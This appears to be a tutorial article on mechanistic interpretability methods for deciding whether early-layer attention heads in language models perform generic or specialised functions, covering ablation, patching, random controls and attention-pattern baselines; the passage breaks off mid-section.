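# Generic or specialised: how to tell what early-layer attention heads do in a language model circuit

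## What early attention heads do, and the two claims made about them

An attention head is a small part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and it moves information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Mistral-7B has 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, often start with a single behaviour, such as choosing a plural noun after "these", and search the model for the heads that produce it. They often find heads in the first few layers. An early head may do something generic, such as copying forward the previous word, or something specialised, such as finding the determiner ("the", "a", "these") of a noun phrase. These two functions look the same on many sentences, because the determiner is the previous word.

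### The parts of the model

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds to it. This description comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

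The model processes text in layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time. Only the heads, therefore, move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Layer numbers start at zero, and "early" means roughly the first third, or layers 0 to 3 in a twelve-layer model.

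A head works in two steps. Standing at position *i*, it compares the state there with the state at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the resulting scores into weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

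Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position *i*, $d_h$ is the head's width, and $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The head then uses the weights to mix information from the positions it attended to, and adds the result to the stream at *i*:

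$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

The first matrix, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what information it moves from there. Position also affects where the head attends. Some models add position vectors to the token vectors at the start, while others use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between them. Either way, a head can learn to favour tokens at a given distance, whatever those tokens are.

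### Circuits, and the experiments behind them

A circuit is a small set of model parts that researchers attribute a behaviour to on causal evidence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a large early example. GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they traced this to 26 heads of seven types. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a particular wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A logit difference of *d* makes the right token *e*<sup>*d*</sup> times as probable as the wrong one, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

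Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero is a rather poor replacement because later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of texts. The choice of set matters because averaging removes information that varies across the set and keeps what stays the same. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information that one name had occurred twice but preserved the sentence's grammar. When they ablated every head outside their circuit this way, 87 percent of the logit difference remained. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other input instead of an average.

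Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. For example, we could run a model on "this old", store a head's output, paste it into a run on "these old" and see whether the preference for a plural noun shrinks. Path patching limits the effect of the copied value to the route from one named part to another. Studying early heads often requires path patching. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on the output, and the earlier heads affected the output through them.

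### Generic operations

The previous-token head has the simplest rule in the catalogue. At "York" in "New York", it attends to "New" and copies some information about that token, so the state at "York" now carries information about both. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the limiting case in a theoretical two-layer construction, where the content part of the first layer's attention is zero and each head retrieves the token at its own fixed distance, whatever that token is. Some heads in trained models come close. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts eight or nine strongly selective previous-token heads in each of three models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B), concentrated in layers 0 to 3. There are exceptions, including the most selective one in OLMo 1B, which is in layer 11, so depth alone is a weak guide to what a head does.

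These heads also matter for ordinary text, outside any particular task. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) measured how much each head of Llama 2-7B contributes to the residual stream, which is a better guide to a head's influence than its attention weights. Nearly all the previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers.

A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token. At the second "John" in the sentence about the store, for example, it attends to the first. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on sequences of random tokens, which is good evidence that the rule does not depend on names. An induction head also finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, but it copies what followed it, so that after "Mrs Dalloway … Mrs" it raises the score of "Dalloway". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer,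 which has already marked "Dalloway" as the token that came after "Mrs". That dependence is one reason to expect previous-token heads in circuits for many kinds of behaviour.

Subword-merging heads help rebuild a word's representation from the pieces the tokenizer split it into, a process called detokenization. If "unbelievable" is split into "un", "believ" and "able", a subword-merging head at "able" attends to "un" and "believ". Ferrando and Voita found such heads in the bottom part of Llama 2-7B, where they matter for the later pieces of words and hardly at all for other tokens. Subword merging counts as generic because it doesn't require grammatical information. Tokenizers usually attach the preceding space to the first piece of a word, as Elhage and colleagues note, so the tokens themselves show where a word begins.

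Some heads spread their attention across many words instead of selecting a few. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found such heads, especially in the lower layers, in BERT, an older model that processes a whole passage in both directions at once. These heads typically gave no single word more than a tenth of their attention, so their output is roughly a blend of everything in the passage. In a recipe, such a head would add a mixture of "oven", "butter" and "dough" to the current position, which gives a fair hint of the topic but loses the word order.

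A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. When their usual pattern is absent, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, known as an attention sink. A duplicate-token head typically does this when it reads a word that has not occurred before. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured every head in Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found that 60 percent of all attention went to sinks, with 84 percent at layer 2. His definition of a sink also includes newlines and the rest of the first 64 positions of a passage, so the figure for the first token alone would be lower. The claim that this attention is idle seems well supported. At both layers he reports, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed the model more than switching the head off.

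In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found an unusual first-layer head in their translation models that points to the rarest words in the sentence. Its rule depends on word frequency rather than position or grammar, and one can state it without any linguistic category.

Oskin found that heads are less specialised than these names suggest. Excluding attention sinks, the previous token received 8.1 percent of the attention in Mistral-7B, and tokens two to eight back received 18.1 percent. The previous token was the largest single destination for 214 of the 1,024 heads. Yet the median head gave only 23 percent of its attention to its main operation, and just one head was nearly pure. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, by contrast, describes its best previous-token heads as doing essentially nothing else. The two works studied different models with different measures,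 and Oskin also finds 191 nearly pure heads when he merges the short distances into one "local" class. A label like "previous-token head" is safest as a description of what a head does most.

### Specialised functions

The classic claims of specialisation concern syntax. Clark and colleagues took the word that each BERT head attended to most as a prediction of the current word's grammatical partner. For determiners in newspaper text, the best head picked the right noun 94.3 percent of the time, while the best fixed rule, "always take the next word", managed 51.7 percent. Another head matched direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, against 40.0 percent for a fixed distance. These strong results do not transfer directly to an early head in a GPT-style model. The determiner head is in layer 8 of twelve, and it attends forwards, from the determiner to a later noun. A model that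 generates text from left to right has no later tokens to attend to.

The evidence that a head tracks grammar rather than position is weaker where grammatical partners usually stand side by side. Voita and colleagues found heads in translation models that attended from verbs to their objects 78 percent of the time, against 41 percent for a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. From adjectives to their nouns, the figures were 82 and 72 percent in one set of models, and 81 and 80 percent in a model trained on film subtitles. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for heads that link verbs with subjects and nouns with pronouns, and found heads that attended to neighbouring tokens. It concluded that the two kinds of attention are difficult to distinguish because related words in English are so often close together.

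Claims about meaning followed the claims about syntax. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes heads in the Pythia models that attend to the word that settles an ambiguity, such as "swung" in "He swung the bat". In the 410-million-parameter model, a few heads did this whatever that word's part of speech. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Ferrando and colleagues list successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "one" into "two". They also summarise an inspection of GPT-2 small that found mainly shallow syntactic features in the output of heads in layers 0 to 3, which is a reason to hesitate before assuming that an early head is generic.

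Other claims concern whole domains. Ferrando and Voita found heads in Llama 2-7B that contribute when the model processes computer code or non-English text, and do little otherwise. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) sorts heads into English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and miscellaneous by the effect of masking them.

### Three questions in one

An attention head is generic if we can state a rule for where it attends and what information it carries without naming a linguistic category, and the rule holds on any text. It is specialised if we have to name a linguistic category or relation to predict what it does. Even with these definitions, asking whether a head is generic or specialised combines three questions that can have different answers.

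The rule that determines where the head attends might depend on distance, token identity, a grammatical relation, or a combination of these. The parsing accuracies of Clark and colleagues are evidence only about this rule.

Heads with the same attention weight on a token can copy different information from it. A head with a weight of 0.9 on "these" might copy the whole token, only the fact that it is plural, or almost nothing, as happens at an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of source "completely separable" from what the head moves, and they illustrate this with a mistake it causes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and so raises the score of "mind" for "keep in mind" and of "bay" for "keep at bay". Because what it carries depends only on "keep", it must also raise the scores for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". They frequently saw errors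 of this sort in their one-layer models.

Inspecting a head's own weights cannot show which behaviours need it, because that depends on what later parts of the model do with its output. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where the repeated name first appeared, not to copy the next word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines attention in layer 1, which reads from the preceding position in both split words and ordinary text. The paper patched the layer's attention output from one run into another and measured how far the final token's late-layer state moved towards the first run. The patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for artificially split words, but only 6.2 percent for pairs of ordinary words such as "the cat" and "a cat". By this measure, the model depends on the layer's attention about eight times as much for split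 words, even though the attention reads from the same position in both cases.

The same head can look generic on one test and specialised on another. For example, a head might always attend one token back, carry only grammatical number, and help with noun endings, verb agreement and pronouns. Its attention pattern is entirely generic, but the head is specialised under the definitions above because it carries only grammatical information. An ablation study over a dozen tasks would find it useful in many of them, which most people would take as a sign of a generic head. Researchers who each tested a different aspect of this head could therefore disagree about the label even if all their data were correct.

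### An example head

The following example and its numbers are invented. An attention head sits in layer 1, the second layer, of a twelve-layer model. After "these old", the model prefers "keys" to "key" as the next token with a logit difference of 3.0, or odds of about 20 to 1. Mean ablation of the head lowers the difference to 1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, so the head accounts for 1.8 of the original 3.0. The model still prefers the plural without the head, so some of the preference comes from elsewhere in the model.

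Claim A is that the head attends one token back. Claim B is that it finds the determiner. Claim B needs careful wording because the noun has not appeared yet at "old". Under this claim, the head would have to attend from inside an unfinished noun phrase to the word that opened it.

Under both claims, the head should attend to "these" on this prompt, and removing it should cause damage, so the drop from 3.0 to 1.2 favours neither. Background knowledge helps only a little. Previous-token heads are common in the lowest layers, which supports A. But English has few determiners, and a layer-1 head could recognise most of them from the token alone, so B does not require an implausible amount of grammar this early in the model.

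Claims A and B disagree on only one of the three questions, where the head attends. Under either claim, the head might carry the whole token "these" or only its plural number, and the model might need that information for plural nouns alone or for split words and repeated names as well. People who call something a "determiner head" tend to mean that it finds determiners, carries what they express, and exists for the sake of noun phrases, but each part needs its own evidence. One extra adjective is enough to distinguish the two claims about attention. At "old" in "these big old", the head attends to "big" under claim A and to "these" under claim B.

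## Checking that the early-layer effect is real

Ablating the example head in layer 1 lowers the preference for "keys" from 3.0 to 1.2. We need to know whether this drop is specific to the head before asking whether the head finds determiners or attends one token back. In many models, removing almost any early head does some harm, and the usual search methods give early layers high scores for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

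### Why early layers score high

Circuit searches usually compare two inputs that differ in a word or two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of activation patching between a clean prompt and a corrupt one that lacks the relevant signal. Noising puts an activation from the corrupt run into the clean run to test whether a part is necessary. Denoising puts one from the clean run into the corrupt run to test whether the part is sufficient.

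Suppose the clean prompt is "these old" and the corrupt prompt is "this old". Before layer 0, the two runs differ only in the vector at the determiner. If we copy that vector from the clean run, the corrupt run becomes identical to the clean run, and the whole preference for "keys" returns. This would happen whatever the model's mechanism, because no information has moved between positions yet. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the final position, so patching "old" must restore the whole preference and patching the determiner must restore none of it. Only the layers in between, where the effect shifts from one position to the other, are evidence about the mechanism.

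The same problem affects individual heads and MLPs. At the determiner, a layer-0 MLP gives different outputs for "these" and "this" because its inputs differ, and patching its output will often shift the model's answer even if the MLP has no special role in grammar.

Layer 0 also matters because later layers depend on it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia 1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They mean-ablated one layer's whole MLP at the subject noun and measured the loss on the correct verb in nats. A rise of one nat divides the verb's probability by about 2.7. Ablating the layer 0 MLP raised the loss by about 0.82 (from 4.05 to 4.86, both rounded), making the correct verb less than half as probable. Ablating the layer 5 MLP lowered the loss by 0.01. The results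 on 80 sentences from Wikipedia were almost identical.

Yao and colleagues described the layer 0 ablation as globally destructive and left the subject-position layer 0 MLP out of their proposed circuit. They also suggested that this MLP might construct the number information that later parts carry to the verb. The rise in loss on the correct verb after ablation fits that idea, but it would also occur if the MLP turned every noun into a form the rest of the model can use.

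Attention heads in layer 0 can be just as hard to tell apart. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each head of a small model with four layers of four heads. Midway through a transition in training, zeroing the most important head raised the loss by 1.41 nats in one version of the task. A search would have ranked that head first, but zeroing any of the other layer-0 heads raised the loss by 1.0 to 1.3 nats, compared with 0.1 to 0.14 for the leading layer-1 heads. After the transition, zeroing any layer-0 head raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The paper attributes this to the layer-0 heads' role in reading the input tokens.

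Some of that damage may come from the zeros themselves. As the paper acknowledges, zeroing a head gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. An early head has more layers after it than a late one, so the error can affect more layers.

### Choosing the contrast and the replacement

A good contrast input changes the information being tested and as little else as possible. Yao and colleagues used pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, with single-token nouns so that all positions line up. For the example head, "this old" is a good contrast to "these old". Replacing "these" with a random word would remove the plural, the determiner and the grammar of the phrase together, so we could not tell which loss caused the drop.

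Choosing a replacement is easier if we split a head's output into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference from that average on input *x*. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation is therefore usually the better way to test what the head does with a particular word.

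For the example head, averaging its output over equal numbers of "this", "these", "that" and "those" phrases removes the information about whether the determiner is singular or plural, but keeps whatever the head does after every determiner. Averaging over ordinary text would remove both. Taking a separate average at each position also helps, because an early head often behaves differently at the first token, where it can attend only to that token. The drop of 1.8 was measured using a balanced set of determiners and a separate average at each position, so it measures the effect of losing the singular/plural information.

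Resample ablation with the contrast input is harsher, since it inserts the wrong information instead of just removing the right information. Yao and colleagues allow for this in their two measures:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

*G* is the model's preference on the original prompt, measured as a difference in log probabilities, which equals the logit difference. $G_{\text{mean}}$ is the preference after mean ablation, $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the preference after pasting in the part's value from the paired prompt, and $G_{\text{other}}$ is the model's preference on that paired prompt. The example head's necessity is (3.0 − 1.2) / 3.0, or 60 percent. Suppose the model scores −3.0 on "this old", and pasting the head's output from that prompt into "these old" lowers the preference to −0.6. This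 raw drop of 3.6 is twice the 1.8 drop from mean ablation, but dividing it by the 6.0 difference between the two prompts gives a sufficiency of 60 percent as well. Raw drops from mean and resample ablation therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 percent of units most responsive to a grammatical contrast and correlated the drops in performance under the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a correlation of 0.97 when they ablated whole circuits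 of heads and MLPs in five newer models. Zero ablation is thus riskiest in GPT-2, where researchers worked out several of the best-known circuits.

Zero ablation can still make sense on broad benchmarks, where no reference set matches all the questions. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it this way to test heads, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head, as measured by removing it completely. For a narrow behaviour such as choosing "keys" after "these old", a matched reference set is easy to build, so mean ablation is the better default.

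The code also has to remove the output of the head being tested. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a hook, the code that intercepts an activation, can ablate the wrong quantity if it is in the wrong place. Each head's output has its own slice of a vector only until the layer's output matrix mixes the slices, so zeroing a slice after that step removes a little of every head's output.

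### Patching one position at a time

Automated searches often give a head one score for the whole prompt. Li and Subramani used methods that sum a head's score over all token positions, and Makou and colleagues kept or pruned each connection at every position at once. For an early head, this combines its output at the word that differs with its output everywhere else.

We should patch the example head separately at "these" and at "old". The token "old" is the same in both prompts, so any difference in the state there must have come through attention. Under both claim A and claim B, the head brings information from "these" to "old", where the model predicts the noun. If most of the effect came from the head's output at "these", both claims would be wrong. In the example, ablating the head only at "old" produces the full drop of 1.8.

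Because the example head is in layer 1, a layer-0 head might already have moved the plural information to "old", and the example head might only be reading it from there. Patching the state at "old" just before layer 1 shows how much number information had arrived by then. This test is unnecessary for a layer-0 head, because its input at "old" contains only the token and its position.

Testing by position can also rule heads out. At the subject noun, the word that differed between prompts, Yao and colleagues took what the heads carried from the noun to itself and replaced it with an average value. The preference for the right verb fell only from 3.48 to 3.43. Attention at that position contributed almost nothing, which justified leaving it out of the circuit.

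### Comparing with random heads from the same layers

A matched-random control repeats the ablation on the same number of other heads, drawn at random from the same layers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran this control ten times for each set of heads he tested. One task was to continue a sequence, such as weekdays or numbers. In each model he chose the five heads that attended most selectively to the last item shown, relative to other positions, and mean-ablated them together. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy, and "±" gives the standard deviation across the ten random draws.

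| Model | Layers of the chosen heads | Accuracy before ablation | Loss, chosen heads | Loss, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 78.8 | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | all in 0 | 80.5 | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0, 0, 1, 7, 10 | 76.3 | 2 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

Comparing the chosen heads with only one random set would have been badly misleading. In Pythia, Xu's first random set caused a drop of 3.4 points, which made the chosen heads look eleven times as damaging as random ones. Over ten random sets, the chosen heads were only 1.8 times as damaging, and one random set caused a drop of 73 points, almost twice that of the chosen heads. In OLMo, the ratio of chosen-head damage to random-head damage fell from about 2 to 1.4. In OLMoE, the chosen heads did less damage than the average random set.

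Xu explains the high variance by the importance of layer 0, where removing any five heads is destructive. That fits OLMo, but Pythia's chosen heads and their controls all come from layer 1 or later. In Pythia, a more likely cause is the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 7. Ablating them as a group lowers performance on this task by 28 points, so a random set would do great damage if it included several of them and little if it included none. If so, the control compares the chosen heads with other heads the task needs, and a small gap doesn't show that the chosen heads are unimportant.

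The OLMo result is also hard to interpret because ablating the chosen heads removed all 80.5 points of the model's accuracy, and accuracy cannot fall below zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* lists this floor among the ways an ablation can mislead, along with the coarseness of accuracy near its ceiling. In Xu's data, on a task where OLMo scored 99.6 percent, ablating five heads reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduced the logit difference by 1.98. Logit differences avoid both problems, so they are usually the better measure for an early head.

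Ten draws are also rather few for a statistical test. If *b* of *m* random sets do at least as much harm as the chosen heads, a standard estimate of the probability that a random set does this much harm is (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1). In Pythia at least one of the ten sets did more harm, so the estimate is at least 2/11, or 0.18. Even if no random set had done as much harm as the chosen heads, the estimate would have been 1/11, or 0.09. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19 draws.

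Ablating specific layer-0 heads can hurt a task much more than ablating random heads from the same layer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a model, still in training, in which ablating four particular layer-0 heads reduced accuracy on a probe task from 0.982 to 0.396, while ablating a random set of four layer-0 heads left it at 0.984. Ablating the four particular heads raised the loss on ordinary text only from 3.47 to 3.57, compared with 4.10 when all sixteen heads in the layer were ablated. Measuring the loss on ordinary text is easy to add to any early-layer ablation. If ablating a head badly damages performance on both the task and ordinary text, the head may just be part of the model's basic input processing.

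Li and Subramani matched their random sets for number and for the mix of heads and MLPs, but not for layer. This is reasonable for testing a whole circuit spread across the model, but it would be too lenient for an early head, because the random heads would mostly come from later layers, where removing a head tends to do less damage. Without any random control, a drop can look far more impressive than it is. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88 percent on average, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 percent.

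Because the example is a single head, we can compare it with all eleven other heads in its layer instead of a sample. Ablating each of those heads separately reduces the logit difference by 0.4 ± 0.3 on average, while ablating the example head reduces it by 1.8, which is more than four standard deviations above that average. Ranking first of twelve would be weak evidence alone, because it would happen by chance one time in twelve, but the gap is large enough for the effect to pass this check.

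### Backup heads

The problems so far mostly exaggerate an early head's importance, but ablation can also understate it. When researchers ablate an important head, other heads sometimes contribute more and compensate for part of its absence. This is called the Hydra effect, a name Makou and colleagues trace to work from 2023. Wang and colleagues saw it in the circuit for "Mary" and "John". A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a head.

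Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time because they do little while the main head is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in that circuit, first by ablating each head alone and then with a conditional method that scores candidates while the heads they might back up are ablated. It evaluated both methods by AUC, the chance that a real backup head ranks above some other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Single ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on whether the head's output was replaced with zero, a mean, a resampled value or random noise. The conditional method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four.

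Ablating groups of heads together can reveal large effects that separate tests miss. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing one set of late heads raised accuracy on a version of the "Mary" and "John" task by 7 points, and removing another lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points and reversed the model's preference between the two names. Early heads can share a function in the same way. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating the strongest of the model's four layer-0 heads later in training reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.60, while ablating all four reduced it to 0.15. An early head that fails the matched-random test is worth ablating again, together with the heads that behave most like it, before dismissing it.

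### New data and a second search method

Most large searches don't patch every part of the model, because each part needs its own run. They estimate the effect from a gradient instead:

$$\text{score} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is a part's output on the original prompt, *a′* is its output on the contrast prompt, and *L* is the measure of performance. The gradient gives the rate at which *L* changes for a tiny change in *a*, and the formula applies that rate to the whole distance from *a* to *a′*. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient is close to zero at *a*. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs, and relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network.

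These scores vary with the data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that EAP-IG returns significantly different circuits on a new sample from the same distribution. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it runs the search separately for each template. Better approximations would not remove all of this variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used exact patching on two tasks in GPT-2 small and still found that a part's importance changed from input to input. Averaging over a limited dataset and then applying a cutoff can turn small changes in score into different circuits.

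Heads seem more stable than the connections between them. Li and Subramani found that, with EAP-IG, a median of 88.6 percent of the heads and MLPs in a single prompt's circuit recurred in the circuits for at least half of that task's prompts. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models and found that the connections differed from run to run and between common and rare words. Yet the connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in the four larger models, and they found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for common and rare words. Finding a head only in the circuit for rare nouns is therefore a poor reason to call it a rare-noun head. It is safer to repeat the search on several fresh samples and keep the heads that recur.

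A second attribution method tests whether the result depends on how the search calculates its scores. Li and Subramani compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. If two circuits of ten parts share four, they contain sixteen different parts, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. If they share seven, it is 7/13, or 0.54. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

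MLPs account for some of that contrast. They made up more than 90 percent of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, and a search that keeps selecting the same few dozen MLPs will produce similar circuits for any task. RelP circuits for different tasks overlapped much less. EAP-IG also selects more parts from early layers than RelP does, so an early head that only EAP-IG finds could be an artifact of the method.

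Attribution methods can agree much more at the top of the ranking. Yao and colleagues scored individual MLP neurons in Pythia 1B with RelP and with integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. When they changed how RelP treats later MLPs, 42 of the top 50 stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. This was one task in one model, and the methods are closely related. Still, the result is a reason to compare the early head's rank under both methods instead of the overlap between whole circuits. Yao and colleagues used these scores only to choose candidates, then intervened on them directly. Directly patching a single early head and its eleven neighbours takes a dozen runs per prompt, so there is little reason to rely on an estimate.

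## Comparing attention patterns with positional baselines

The example head passed the checks on its effect, so the next step is to find out where it attends. At "old" in "these old", it gives "these" an attention weight of 0.81, which fits both claim A (it attends one token back) and claim B (it attends to the determiner). The quickest way to tell them apart is to run the model on ordinary text and count how often the head attends most strongly to the token each claim predicts. Since the determiner is usually the previous word, a head that tracks only position can still match claim B often.

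### Scoring one head against both claims

For every word that follows a determiner in the same noun phrase, we find the earlier word it attends to most. We count a hit for claim A if that earlier word is immediately before it, and a hit for claim B if that earlier word is the determiner. Many words are hits for both claims. Both scores should come from the same words, because otherwise a difference between them might only reflect different samples.

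The count has to exclude attention to the first token, because otherwise the first token would nearly always receive the strongest attention in many heads. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57 percent of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and over 97 percent in some heads. A head's attention to the current word is usually excluded too, as in the test for GPT-2-type models in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026). A smaller problem is that these exclusions can make very weak attention count fully. When a head puts 0.97 on the first token, the largest weight within the remaining 0.03 counts as much as a weight of 0.81 would. A minimum weight would prevent this, and it helps to report how many words fall below it.

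The comparison also needs a rule for words that the tokenizer splits. Clark and colleagues added up the attention to all the pieces of a word and averaged the attention from them, and later studies have kept this convention. But it can make the evidence for claim B look stronger than it is. For example, if the tokenizer splits "unusual" in "these unusual" into "un" and "usual", a previous-token head at "usual" attends to "un", which isn't counted because it is part of the same word. At "un", the head attends to "these", so the averaged score shows the whole word attending to the determiner. Scoring only single-token words avoids this problem.

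For claim B, we have to define the target ourselves, as the determiner that opened the current noun phrase. Most studies take grammatical partners from a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "these old keys", both "these" and "old" depend on "keys", so the parse doesn't link them to each other. If we used a standard parse, we would therefore count the example head's attention from "old" to "these" as a miss, even if claim B were true.

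### When a head counts as positional

Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token. For Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita instead counted a head as a previous-token head if it got more than half of its influence from the previous token in at least 70 percent of cases. Influence here depends on both the head's attention weights and the information the head carries.

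These criteria select different heads. A head that always puts 0.30 on the previous token and spreads the rest thinly passes the 90 percent test but would normally fail the newer one. A head that puts 0.95 on the previous token three quarters of the time and attends elsewhere the rest of the time fails the 90 percent test but should pass the newer one. The first kind seems to have been rare in Voita and colleagues' models, where the average maximum weight was above 0.8 for every positional head. Clark and colleagues used averages, and found four BERT heads that gave more than half of their attention to the previous token. However, a head that gives a steady 0.5 can have the same average as one that alternates between 1 and 0.

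A newer paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides a head's attention to the target position by the attention that a typical other position would get. A ratio of 30 is enough to assign a head to a class, and 100 is enough to put it in the previous-token circuit. The paper's printed formula uses uniform attention as the denominator, which caps the ratio at 255 for a text of 256 tokens, but the paper reports a previous-token head with a ratio of 27,776. The denominator was probably the head's measured attention to other positions, which the paper uses elsewhere. A head that puts 0.99 of its attention on the previous token leaves 0.01 to be split among about 254 others, which gives a ratio of about 25,000.

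With either denominator, a ratio of 100 is a fairly low threshold. In a 256-token text, it requires a weight of 0.39 under the printed formula and 0.28 under the measured one. In a 1,024-token text, a weight of about 0.1 would be enough. Ratios from texts of different lengths therefore shouldn't be compared, and the raw weight should be reported with the ratio.

The same paper has two refinements worth copying. It first labelled heads by their attention at the last position of the text, then repeated the test at five positions, and seven of nine previous-token labels held at all five. For induction heads, it also measured attention to randomly chosen positions, 500 times per model, to see how high a ratio can get by chance. Other studies rank heads instead. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) assigns classes from head scores and lists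 ten previous-token heads in each of two small models. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, these heads range from layer 0 to layer 20. A head's place in such a list means little without its score, because a ranking has a top ten even when all the scores are low.

A head's label can also depend on how the categories are defined. Ferrando and Voita require a subword-merging head to get more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70 percent of cases, to have almost no influence on the first piece, and not to be a previous-token head. When a word is split in two, the earlier piece is the previous token, so a head that acts mostly on two-piece words could fit both descriptions, and its label would then depend on which test is applied first.

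### Why a previous-token head can pass as syntactic

Vig and Belinkov found a clear case of the confound. Using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they measured the share of each GPT-2 small head's attention that connected two words in a dependency relation. Head 11 in layer 4 had the highest share, at 0.42, making it the most syntactic head in the model by this measure.

They also measured how much each head's attention changed from one sentence to another:

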